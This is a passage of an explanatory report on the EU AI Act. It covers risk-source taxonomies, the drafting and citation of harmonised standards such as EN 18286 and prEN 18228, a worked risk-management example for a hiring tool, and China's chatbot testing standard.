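Whenever raters linked a requirement to an AI-specific risk source, they also wrote down a short name for it. This produced 107 labels for 44 requirements, including 17 requirements that ended up in another category after the vote. Two researchers merged labels with the same meaning, kept only those they could trace to the text of the Act, and arrived at 40 risk sources in three clusters:

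| Cluster | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data governance | 17 | Inaccurate labels; insufficiently representative data; harmful data bias; leaks of sensitive information |
| Human–AI interaction | 13 | Automation bias; overseers with too little skill; no way to stop the system; output that people cannot interpret |
| Technical and cybersecurity | 10 | Insufficient accuracy; lack of robustness; self-reinforcing bias; data poisoning |

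The list is uneven because it follows the structure of the Act. "Vulnerability against cybersecurity-related attacks" is listed separately from model poisoning, which is one such attack. Unsuitable hardware appears under human–AI interaction, apparently because the Act mentions hardware in its article on instructions for use. Three entries on sensitive information refer to a paragraph of Article 10 that the Omnibus has since deleted, although the safeguards they are based on remain in Article 4a.

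A rough comparison of the 40 risk sources with the 24 AI hazards of 2023 suggests that neither list could replace the other. Both include incorrect labels, biased data, data poisoning, poor robustness and unsuitable hardware. The 40 risk sources have no separate entries for overfitting, poor data splitting, data drift or concept drift, while the 24 hazards do not include automation bias, untrained overseers or a missing stop function. A provider of the hiring tool who used only the 2023 list could examine the data thoroughly but never check whether recruiters were able to overrule a score.

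Schnitzer and colleagues write that the Act's requirements do not explicitly address explainability, distribution shift (a change in the data after training) or emergent behaviour (behaviour that developers did not plan or expect). The claim about explainability is hard to reconcile with their own list, which includes "AI output lacks interpretability". Article 13 also requires, where applicable, information about the system's ability to explain its output. They may mean that the Act does not require anyone to understand the model's inner workings, but they do not make this distinction.

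Their claim about distribution shift is better supported. Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout the life cycle, which a system can lose when its data changes, but the article does not name this cause. For emergent behaviour, a recital of the Omnibus lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address. Recitals give the reasons for a law, so this one does not specify what a provider should test.

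### How reliable is the count?

The raters agreed least on AI-specific risk sources, the category that matters most for the study. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several raters, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement. It was 0.73 for documentation, 0.66 for process and 0.61 for AI-specific risk sources. By a common convention, 0.61 is the lowest value that counts as "substantial" agreement.

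If each rater linked 31% of the requirements to a risk source, the same share as in the final result, a kappa of 0.61 would mean that a typical pair disagreed on roughly 15 of the 87 requirements. Two such raters would agree by chance on 0.31² + 0.69² ≈ 57% of the requirements, so a kappa of 0.61 corresponds to agreement on about 0.57 + 0.61 × 0.43 ≈ 83%. The pair with the lowest kappa, 0.46, would disagree on about 20, which is a lot when only 27 requirements were linked to a risk source in the final result.

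The published values may also overstate how well the raters agreed. The raters first practised on 21 of the 87 requirements, comparing answers and revising the instructions until they agreed well enough. They then rated all 87, so the results include the 21 they had already discussed. Agreement on the other 66 was probably lower.

All four raters worked at Siemens and had similar technical backgrounds, so their agreement shows that they applied the categories consistently, but not necessarily correctly. A lawyer might well regard the duty to identify risks to fundamental rights as more than a process. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for raters with legal expertise.

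The 31% figure is therefore uncertain. It would rise to 51% (44 of 87) if one rater's opinion were enough to link a requirement to an AI hazard. The finding about Article 9 is much more certain, because anyone can check that the article contains no list of AI hazards.

### Who fills in the rest?

A provider that dealt with all 40 risk sources could still violate the Act by overlooking a foreseeable risk that is not among them. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore describe their list as a minimum and warn against using it as a compliance checklist. The provider of the hiring tool would have to realise, without any prompt from the Act, that the job may change and make the old scores useless. It would also have to decide how large a gap between men's and women's scores is acceptable. The lender with the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could also decide what was acceptable, but under the Act a public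 authority can challenge the provider's decision.

The EU left most of this detail to harmonised standards, which give providers who follow them a presumption of conformity. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updates. prEN 18228, the standard meant to explain how to carry out Article 9, was still a draft.

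## How does a technical standard gain legal force in the EU, and who controls its writing?

A European standard is a private document that companies buy and need not follow. It gains legal force when the European Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity. The quality management standard, EN 18286, is the first to reach this stage under the AI Act.

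### The route through the committee

Since 1985, EU product laws have often set out only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. The AI Act uses the current version of this system, the New Legislative Framework. Article 10, for instance, requires a hiring tool's data to be "sufficiently representative", and a standard can specify how to measure that.

The European Commission described most of the route in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, adds details of the voting. The steps are these:

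1. The Commission sends the European standards organisations a request. For the AI Act, it asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on subjects from risk management to cybersecurity, and on quality management and conformity assessment.
2. Experts in the joint AI committee, JTC 21, write a draft. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, appoint them.
3. The draft goes out for public enquiry. Anyone can comment through a national body, and the national bodies have 12 weeks to vote and send comments.
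4. The committee revises the draft, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on it.
5. The Commission checks whether the standard covers the legal requirements. If it does, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins.

Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. They explain the law to the experts but do not draft or vote. The Commission says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the law's objectives, but its power to refuse citation gives it a good deal of influence. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and criticised their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together.

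The reviewers use a checklist to assess, among other things, whether a standard leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could repeat its tests. Even after citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object that a standard does not satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

### What a provider does without a standard

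The duties in the Act apply whether or not a standard exists. Smith points out that without one, providers have to interpret the legal text themselves. The provider of the hiring tool would decide what "sufficiently representative" means for job applications, describe its solution in the technical documentation, and risk an authority reading the words more strictly. An assurance case is well suited to explaining the provider's interpretation and how its solution meets it.

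Providers of most high-risk systems, including the hiring tool, then assess conformity themselves under a procedure called internal control. They check that their quality management system and technical documentation meet the Act's requirements.

An outside assessor, known as a notified body, is required mainly for biometric systems and regulated products. Under Article 43, the provider of a biometric system may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. As long as neither exists, it must use a notified body, whereas the provider of the hiring tool loses only legal certainty. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, monitors the approved management system and assesses proposed changes to it.

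For a regulated product, such as the program that flags strokes on brain scans, the AI requirements become part of the assessment it must already undergo under product law.

Article 41 allows the Commission to write technical rules itself, called "common specifications", if, for example, the standards organisations miss their deadline. Following them gives a provider the same presumption of conformity as following a standard. They are harder to depart from than a standard, because the provider must then show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

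In its February reply, the Commission wrote that it had no plans for common specifications and might issue guidance instead, but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. It prefers standards because they reflect the state of the art and a consensus among industry and social groups. Writing common specifications would also require a small number of officials to answer the questions that have delayed a committee of nearly 200 people.

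### Two missed deadlines

The Commission made its request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, and set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. In June 2025, the Commission updated the request and extended the deadline to August, but the two bodies missed that too, according to the European Parliament. The second deadline was hardly realistic, since the first draft to reach public enquiry, on quality management, did so on 30 October 2025.

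The history of that draft explains part of the delay. ISO/IEC 42001 had seemed to already meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system, but in May 2024 the Commission's AI Office indicated that it did not fully match the Act. The Commission later ruled it unsuitable, partly because of its organisational definition of risk. The standards bodies approved a project for a European replacement only in October 2024, six months before the first deadline.

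In October 2025, the technical boards adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up the work, as reported in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The quality management draft then failed its enquiry vote in January 2026. It fell short both in the number of national bodies in favour and in the count weighted by population, and it attracted 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). (ETUC is the European Trade Union Confederation.)

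The committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to deal with disputed comments, and the revised text passed its formal vote in June. CEN-CENELEC published it in July. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, nearly three years and five months after the original request.

By then the late standards had contributed to the postponement of the high-risk duties, and people who apply for jobs through a high-risk hiring tool will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection. Some companies with experts on the committee may sell high-risk systems and so benefit from the extra time. The faults the Commission found and the 1,288 comments suggest more ordinary causes for the delay than deliberate stalling. Still, although companies want the legal certainty that a standard offers, the arrangement gives them little reason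 to finish the standards quickly.

### EN 18286

Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, and EN 18286 sets out how to build one. The October 2025 draft begins with a strategy for complying with the law. It then covers management responsibilities, staff competence, design, testing, data management, suppliers, changes to the AI system, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. An annex describes how to consult interested parties about fundamental rights, but it is informative and so contains no requirements.

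In EN 18286, "quality" means compliance with the Act's obligations for providers. Smith notes that this surprises people who know ordinary quality management, where it largely means meeting customers' requirements. A hiring tool that discriminates against women would be poor quality under EN 18286 even if it met employers' requirements.

The lender with the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would have to meet further requirements if it sold its loan-scoring model in the EU. According to a comparison by BSI (2026), 42001 does not cover a strategy for legal compliance, reporting serious incidents, or communicating with authorities and notified bodies. Its performance evaluation concerns the organisation, whereas the Act requires monitoring of each AI system in use. BSI sells standards, so it has an interest in showing that companies need another one, but the gaps it lists correspond to specific duties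 in Article 17.

42001 also lets the provider pick from a list of controls, which, according to Smith, a harmonised standard may not do. The lender would not have to start again, though, because the draft has annexes that match its clauses to those of 42001 and ISO 9001.

EN 18286 leaves out most of what determines whether the hiring tool treats people fairly. It requires a process for managing data and testing the tool, but the details of risk management, bias, accuracy and human oversight belong in other standards. A provider that follows EN 18286 gains the presumption of conformity for Article 17 only. An authority can still find a breach of Article 10 if the provider's data set is biased.

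EN 18286 gives providers a fixed reference for organising their work and market surveillance authorities a common benchmark for judging it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerated when it announced that "this standard changes everything", since the standard covers one article of the Act and had no legal effect until its citation eleven weeks later.

### The other drafts

The stages given below for drafts still in development come from the ETUC newsletter of February 2026, except those for risk management and bias, which come from CEN-CENELEC's mid-2026 update, *European standards supporting the AI Act*.

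| Draft | Subject | Articles | Latest stage reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Public enquiry until the end of July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | 10 | Working draft, with comments from the committee's participants in spring 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data sets | 10 | Revision in early 2026; the committee planned to send it to the Commission by 15 June |
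| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12, 13, 14 | With the Commission in early 2026, before public enquiry |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Due to go to the Commission in February 2026, before public enquiry |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | 12, in part | Public enquiry until 10 February 2026 |

JTC 21 is also working on cybersecurity and conformity assessment. The planned European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 will give no presumption of conformity under the Act.

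EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its public enquiry to its citation, including the failed vote. If the other drafts take as long, they must enter public enquiry by about 18 December 2026 to be cited before the duties for Annex III uses begin on 2 December 2027. The risk management draft entered enquiry well before that date. The bias draft was still a working draft in the spring, although its subject matters most to people who apply for jobs or loans. A smoother vote would save some months, but providers also need time to apply a standard once they have it, so the provider of the hiring tool would be unwise to wait for the bias standard.

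### Who sits on the committee?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominate the drafting of AI standards and that the public cannot find out whom the experts work for. It wanted the Commission to introduce rules like those for its own expert groups, so that the public could read the minutes and working documents and see each expert's affiliation. Consultants would also have to name their clients.

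The Commission replied that it has no official statistics on the experts' employers. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each person. CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal who said what without consent, unless the official minutes include it.

The Commission cited a spring 2025 survey as evidence that industry does not dominate. Civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the experts in the survey. ETUC reports that 146 of 195 eligible participants responded and cautions that the sample may not be representative. With 49 people not responding, the survey cannot show which side has the majority. If 74 respondents, just over half, came from outside industry, the share of all eligible participants from outside industry could range from 38% (74 ÷ 195), if all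 49 non-respondents came from companies, to 63% (123 ÷ 195), if none did.

A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. An expert whose employer pays for two days of committee work a week can write far more of a draft than a volunteer who joins a monthly call. An "independent" expert may have clients, so the complainant wants consultants to name their clients.

The Commission argues that industry should have a central role because the work requires technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. It also argues that conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would exclude anyone whose employer provides AI systems. Although this is a good argument against banning such people, it is a weak argument against publishing their employers' names, which would not exclude anybody. The Commission's only response on disclosure is that someone would have to assess its effect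 on CEN-CENELEC's business model. That model relies on selling standards, and a list of employers is unlikely to compete with them.

### What unions and consumer groups can do

EU law gives four kinds of interest a recognised place in standards work: small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers. The EU helps to pay for their organisations. These are the average annual grants for all their standards work, of which AI is only a part:

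| Organisation | Represents | EU grants per year | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

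Trade unions and civil society groups can influence the text of a standard. ETUC contributed to the risk management draft and proposed more guidance on reducing bias when the committee circulated its working draft in March 2026. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, ANEC says it pressed for clear consumer protections in EN 18286 from the start. Other groups, including the children's rights organisation 5Rights and Equinet, the network of equality bodies, also take part.

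None of the four organisations has a vote, however. The national standards bodies decide, so a union that wants to affect the result has to persuade them country by country. The Commission acknowledges that long procedures, costs and a lack of specialist skills make participation difficult. Only one of the four represents workers, and it receives the smallest grant, although the Act's high-risk uses include recruitment and the management of workers.

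### Who may read the texts?

The complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and held that the Commission must monitor their development in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (5 March 2024), the Commission had refused to release harmonised standards to two non-profit organisations. The Court ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards because of their legal effects.

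The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law. EN 18286 has been one of them since it was cited in October. Shops still sell it, but a rejected job applicant can now ask the Commission for the text to find out what the provider of the hiring tool should have done. The Commission argues that a standard has no legal effect before citation and that the judgment does not apply to it. It says it must also refuse access to preparatory documents, including agendas and minutes, because disclosure would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests.

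In April 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, replied in a letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had ruled only on finished standards and had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission is therefore right that the judgment does not oblige it to release these records, but another public interest could still require their release. The commercial argument for withholding documents is strongest for drafts, which resemble the standards CEN-CENELEC sells, and much weaker for minutes, which few people would buy.

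A reader who first sees a standard after its citation can no longer change it. CEN and CENELEC point to the public enquiry, which is open to all interested parties through the national bodies, but the committee has made most of its choices by then. The two organisations also told the Ombudsman that they had done more to inform the public about AI standards than about others. They cited a website, a LinkedIn group and ETUC's newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. The newsletter gives stages and dates but carries a warning that all ongoing projects are confidential.

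### The Ombudsman's decision

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission has taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. Anjinho thus rejected the most serious charge, that the Commission endorses private rules without proper scrutiny.

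On transparency, she sided more with the complainant. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get standards bodies to open up their procedures, and added a series of suggestions. Two days later, her office published the result as *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). These suggestions are not binding, so neither the Commission nor CEN-CENELEC has to publish minutes because of them.

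Binding changes would have to come from legislation. In autumn 2026, the Commission proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the one from 2012. Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the proposal adds requirements on transparency and inclusivity, makes standards easier to access and addresses common specifications. Adach's organisation, the open source advocacy group OpenForum Europe, welcomes the proposal because it should also help open source communities take part in standardisation.

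SMEUnited, the association of small firms, objects that the proposal could reduce small firms' role in standardisation to supporting EU legislation, in a statement published by EUbusiness as *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). The Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the text, so new transparency rules may come too late for the AI standards that JTC 21 is drafting now.

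## How does the draft European risk management standard get from hazards to decisions?

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify the system's risks and reduce them to an acceptable level, but it does not set out a procedure. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard of May 2026, prEN 18228, provides one that runs from describing what the system is for to monitoring it after sale. The draft requires criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable, but leaves the choice of criteria to the provider.

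The draft is 71 pages long. Anyone can read the contents list, introduction, scope and many of the definitions for free, but CEN-CENELEC's full text costs €173.40 from the German standards body DIN.

### A hiring tool, step by step

In this example, a provider applies the draft to the tool that ranks job applications. The steps and their order come from the draft's clause headings. The provider's decisions and all the figures are fictional.

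The provider begins with its risk acceptability criteria, which the draft covers before the risk analysis. One criterion is that, of every 1,000 women with a career break who apply, at most one may lose a place on a shortlist because of the tool.

The risk analysis starts with the intended purpose. The provider describes the tool as an aid that sorts applications for office jobs, so that recruiters read the most promising ones first but still read them all. The intended purpose also includes what the provider advertises, so if its brochure says that recruiters need only read the top fifth, the provider has to assess that as normal use.

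The provider then identifies reasonably foreseeable misuse, which can be deliberate or accidental. For example, recruiters might reject the bottom half of the list without reading it. The definition also covers interaction with other AI systems, so the provider adds the case of an employer whose software reads the ranking and sends rejections without involving a recruiter.

The provider then looks for hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations. Guide 51 has no term "risk scenario". The provider uses it for the events that lead from the hazard to the hazardous situation:

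| Hazard | Risk scenario | Hazardous situation | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past hiring decisions that penalised career breaks | The model learns to lower the scores of people with gaps in their CVs, most of them women | A well-qualified woman with a gap applies for a job | Discrimination |
| Software that misreads some file formats | A CV written with software for blind people arrives garbled and gets a low score | A blind applicant uses that software | Discrimination |
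| Health details in the tool's logs | A technician opens the logs without permission | An applicant has mentioned an illness | Breach of privacy |

The draft keeps Guide 51's broad definition of a hazard, so another provider could call the biased ranking the hazard and the old hiring decisions its cause. The choice of label matters less when the provider documents the whole chain.

To estimate the first risk, the provider needs the probability and severity of the harm. Each year, 40,000 women with a career break apply through the tool, and 8,000 of them are good enough for a shortlist. The tool ranks 800 of the 8,000 too low. Recruiters who read every application notice half of these mistakes, so 400 women lose a place, or ten in every 1,000 women with a career break who apply. The provider then evaluates the risk against its criterion and finds that it is ten times the limit.

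Testing has its own clause between evaluation and control, with headings for a test plan, tests in real-world conditions and test reports. The provider can measure ranking mistakes on old applications that experts have graded. It has to watch recruiters at work to find out how many mistakes they notice. If real applicants take part, they may have to give informed consent.

The clause on risk control ranks measures in order of priority. The Act itself puts design changes first and information for users last. The provider therefore first retrains the model on how well employees later performed, which cuts the number of women ranked too low from 800 to 80. As a safeguard, it then hides each score until the recruiter has read the application. In a trial, recruiters who worked this way noticed three quarters of the mistakes. Finally, the provider offers training on career breaks, but leaves it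 out of the calculation because it has no evidence that the training works.

| Version of the tool | Women ranked too low | Mistakes that recruiters notice | Women who lose a place | Per 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 800 | Half | 400 | 10 |
| Retrained | 80 | Half | 40 | 1 |
| Retrained, score hidden at first | 80 | Three quarters | 20 | 0.5 |
| Retrained, low-ranked applications left unread | 80 | None | 80 | 2 |

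Retraining alone just meets the limit, but the figure of 80 comes from a test in which the tool ranked 10 of 1,000 good applications too low. With 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 1.7%, or 136 women out of 8,000. If recruiters noticed half of those mistakes, 68 women would lose a place, which is above the limit of 40. If they noticed three quarters, 34 would, which is within the limit. The provider therefore needs the safeguard as well as retraining.

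The risk in the last row exceeds the limit even on the best estimate. According to the draft's introduction, the acceptability criteria must also cover foreseeable misuse, so the provider cannot simply blame the employer. The provider therefore removes the button that rejects many applications at once.

After checking each residual risk, the provider evaluates the overall residual risk, using criteria set through a separate process in the draft. Suppose the file-format fault still keeps 0.8 in 1,000 blind applicants off the shortlist. That risk and the career-break risk are each below one in 1,000, but a blind woman with a career break faces both, and her combined risk is about 1.3 in 1,000. The privacy risk is harder to include because a leaked health record and a lost shortlist place have no common unit.

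Once the tool is on sale, the provider collects and reviews information from its use. It compares different employers' shortlists and finds that women with career breaks have almost disappeared from one employer's. That employer's software has started to reject the bottom half of every list automatically. The provider blocks the connection and revises its estimate of how common this misuse is. The draft repeats the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider may therefore have to treat this as a serious incident even though nobody has been injured.

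### What happens if a provider ignores Annex A?

Annex A, the closest thing to a hazard list in the draft, gives about five pages of example hazards with their risk scenarios, hazardous situations and harms. The contents list of DIN's German and English edition, *Risikomanagement für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), shows that a table links these four elements, much as the provider's table does for the hiring tool.

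The annex is only informative, so a provider can follow the standard without using it. ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter and requires a company to justify leaving out any control in its annex.

Ignoring Annex A is still unwise, because the provider has to identify hazards under the main part of the standard and the Act requires it to find all known and reasonably foreseeable risks. If an applicant suffers a harm that the annex describes, the provider will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. But the annex's five pages cannot cover everything from marking exams to prioritising emergency calls, so a provider that deals only with the examples will probably miss some hazards.

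Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, also lists a planned technical report with a checklist for AI risk management. Like the annex, the report will not oblige two providers of hiring tools to check for the same hazards. The standard could make them do so with little extra work by requiring a written reason for each example a provider sets aside, as Schnitzer and colleagues did with their 24 hazards.

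### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

The draft requires the provider's acceptability criteria to be objective, but its scope explicitly leaves the acceptable level of risk open. ISO 14971 also leaves that level to the makers of medical devices.

The number of women who lose a place depends on that level. With a limit of one in 1,000, the provider of the hiring tool had to retrain the model and add a safeguard, and 20 women a year lose a place. With a limit of ten in 1,000, the original tool would have passed, and 400 women a year would lose one. Both limits are objective in the sense that anyone can check a test result against them.

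The committee may once have planned to give more help. In February 2026, while a revised scope was awaiting approval, ETUC said the draft contained methods for determining whether a set of measures achieves an acceptable level of risk. The scope of the May draft does not mention such methods, but the draft has clauses on how to establish the criteria and a one-page annex on the evidence for them.

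There are good reasons not to set a numerical limit. The standard has to cover every kind of high-risk system, and an error rate of one in 1,000 might be excellent for a hiring tool but alarming for software that prioritises emergency calls, because a control centre with 500,000 calls a year would misjudge 500 of them. A fixed limit could also go out of date. Under the draft, providers are expected to take the generally acknowledged state of the art into account, but a company that already met an official limit would have little reason to adopt a better method.

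Setting a number would also be a political decision. In an inquiry into AI standards, the European Ombudsman noted that CEN and CENELEC have to make "broader discretionary choices" about protecting safety and fundamental rights, as well as technical ones. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, workers and civil society groups, insists in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* that standards remain technical tools and do not regulate workers' rights or working conditions. A limit on how many women a hiring tool may wrongly reject would come close to such regulation.

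The main objection is that the provider judges its own product and saves money by choosing a lenient limit. This is a bigger problem for hiring tools than for medical devices. Patients usually bear a device's risks and also get its benefits, and an outside body checks the riskier devices. With the hiring tool, the employer benefits while the applicants bear the risk, and the provider needs no outside check before sale.

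The draft defines acceptable risk by the current values of society, so a provider should not rely only on its own preferences. A note to the definition of "consultation" describes consultation as useful for bringing different views into the criteria, but a note to a definition cannot require a provider to consult anyone. The draft also uses the term "proxies" for organisations that can represent affected people, such as advocacy groups. A women's organisation might well have rejected a limit of ten in 1,000.

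In an update on CEN-CENELEC's website, the trade union confederation ETUC says the standard's adoption is particularly important because all high-risk systems, including those for the workplace, will need to demonstrate conformity with it. This overstates the standard's force, since a provider may comply with Article 9 in another way. But many providers will want the presumption of conformity that the Joint Research Centre describes. An authority that considers ten in 1,000 too lenient would then have to challenge a company that had followed an officially recognised procedure.

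The argument against a single number for all high-risk AI is convincing, but it does not rule out limits for particular uses. The draft's introduction allows for other standards or laws that require specific methods for a particular system. A standard for recruitment could require that a tool wrongly reject no more people than recruiters do without it. Publishing the criteria would also help, because applicants and unions could then compare providers' limits.

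### Can a breach of rights have a probability and a severity?

The draft applies the same definition of risk to injuries and to interference with fundamental rights. The definition works well for a broken leg but is much harder to apply to discrimination or a loss of privacy.

It can be difficult to decide when harm has occurred. The draft defines interference as an impairment of the protection that a right provides, which, according to a note, can occur without anyone being disadvantaged. Looking at someone's data without consent, for example, is enough to interfere with their right to privacy. In the hiring example, the provider counted the 400 women who lost a place on the shortlist. But if a lower score because of a career break already impairs the protection against discrimination, the harm reaches every woman whose score drops, including those who would not have been shortlisted anyway.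 If the original tool lowers the scores of all 40,000 women, the probability of harm is 100% instead of 1%.

The draft defines severity as a measure of a hazard's possible consequences, which causes a related problem. A technician who reads an applicant's health details and then forgets them has interfered with the applicant's privacy, but there may be no further consequences. A provider that counts only further consequences would give this breach a severity close to zero, so providers have to treat the breach itself as a consequence and decide how serious it is.

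Counting complaints does not help much in estimating the probability, because most rejected applicants never learn how the tool scored them. The draft makes the general point that an interference can occur without the person's knowledge. It also states that people's own perceptions may be taken into account but are not decisive.

Legal tests also differ from risk assessments. The draft distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may limit under any circumstances, from qualified rights, which may be interfered with under certain conditions set by law. A hospital that must check the criminal records of everyone it hires interferes with the privacy of all of them, but the check can still be lawful. Unlawful discrimination remains unlawful even if it affects only one applicant in 1,000. If an employer uses a criterion that puts women at a disadvantage, a court will ask whether the criterion serves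 a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. The provider's limit does not show whether the criterion meets those conditions.

For an absolute right, such as the right not to suffer degrading treatment, the only acceptable probability of interference is zero. No test can demonstrate that, since even 3,000 trials without an incident only rule out rates above about one in 1,000. The provider would therefore have to make interference impossible by design or give up the product.

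Annex C, another informative annex of about five pages, deals with these matters. According to the headings in DIN's edition, it covers who has a legal duty to respect fundamental rights, the scope and character of the protection, and how to judge the extent of an interference. Who has the duty matters because some rights bind only the state, while others, such as protection against discrimination at work, can also bind private companies. A provider that sells the same tool to a ministry and a supermarket may therefore have to consider more rights for the ministry.

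Some human rights organisations do use likelihood and severity. Two of them, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, published a guide in December 2025 to assessing how AI systems affect fundamental rights. ETUC reports that the guide recommends structured discussion of how severe and likely the negative effects are, and involves people who may be affected, their representatives and fundamental rights experts. This is good evidence that the two measures help an organisation decide which problems to tackle first, but weaker evidence that they can show when a provider has done enough.

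A cautious provider would therefore check the law before calculating anything. If the law forbids the interference, a low probability does not make it acceptable, and the provider should keep looking for ways to prevent it. The acceptability criteria can then help the provider decide how much testing and monitoring to do for the remaining risk of error. In the hiring example, the 20 women who still lose a place still have their legal claims, even though the provider has met its own limit.

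### The vote and the second German enquiry

Work on the standard began in April 2024. CEN-CENELEC's draft was due to enter public enquiry by 12 February 2025 but entered it on 7 May 2026, almost 15 months late. The enquiry lasted until the end of July. The Swedish and Finnish standards bodies closed their comment periods earlier, on 1 July (SIS, 2026) and 9 July (SFS, 2026). The public listings do not include the result of the vote.

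Germany then appeared to hold a second enquiry on the same CEN-CENELEC draft, prEN 18228:2026, from 11 September to 11 November 2026. In May, DIN had published the draft only in English. It has since withdrawn that edition, and the September edition is in German and English. DIN gives no reason for the new comment period, but it most likely opened one because the German translation was ready. Autumn comments came too late for the European vote, though DIN could still use them if the committee revises the text.

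If the draft passed in July, many comments may not affect the first edition. Under the October 2025 measures to speed up AI standards, CEN-CENELEC can skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and leave the comments for the next version. Critics of the acceptability criteria might then have to wait years for a change. If the draft failed, as the quality management standard did, the committee has to revise it first, which takes longer but gives critics a chance to improve it.

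The draft is expected to be published on 30 March 2027, according to its catalogue entry. The quality management standard was cited in the Official Journal 94 days after its adoption on 12 July 2026, according to the dates in Digital Policy Alert. At the same pace, the risk management standard would gain legal effect in early July 2027, five months before the duties for hiring tools begin.

Even then, providers might not be able to apply it fully, because some of its requirements depend on another draft, prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. CEN-CENELEC lists that draft as a normative reference with the year of publication still blank.

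## How do countries outside the EU tie hazard lists and standards to law?

The EU leaves it to providers to do much of the search for hazards and to decide what level of risk is acceptable. China tells chatbot makers which risks to test for and what score they need. Texas shields some companies that follow a voluntary framework, and Colorado has repealed a law that did something similar. Britain relies on safety cases in its most dangerous industries. South Korea has a general AI law but has not finished the detailed rules.

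### China: 31 risks and a pass mark

China's hazard list is in the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, such as chatbots, but not models that only score loan applications.

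An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. The provider has to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting separatism; harming the national image; pornography | At least 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By gender, age, ethnicity or health | At least 50 |
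| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property; disclosing trade secrets | At least 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's health; defamation; breach of privacy | At least 20 |
| Failings in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content; content that does not help the user | At least 20 |

Most of these are kinds of bad output, whereas the 24 AI hazards are root causes. A provider can learn from the list what its chatbot must not produce, but not where in the training process to look for the fault. Four entries are catch-alls, such as "other types of discriminatory content", which make the list nominally complete but give a tester little guidance.

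The standard also sets sample sizes and pass marks:

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by people and separately by software | 1,000 questions for each check | 90% free of all 31 risks |
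| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

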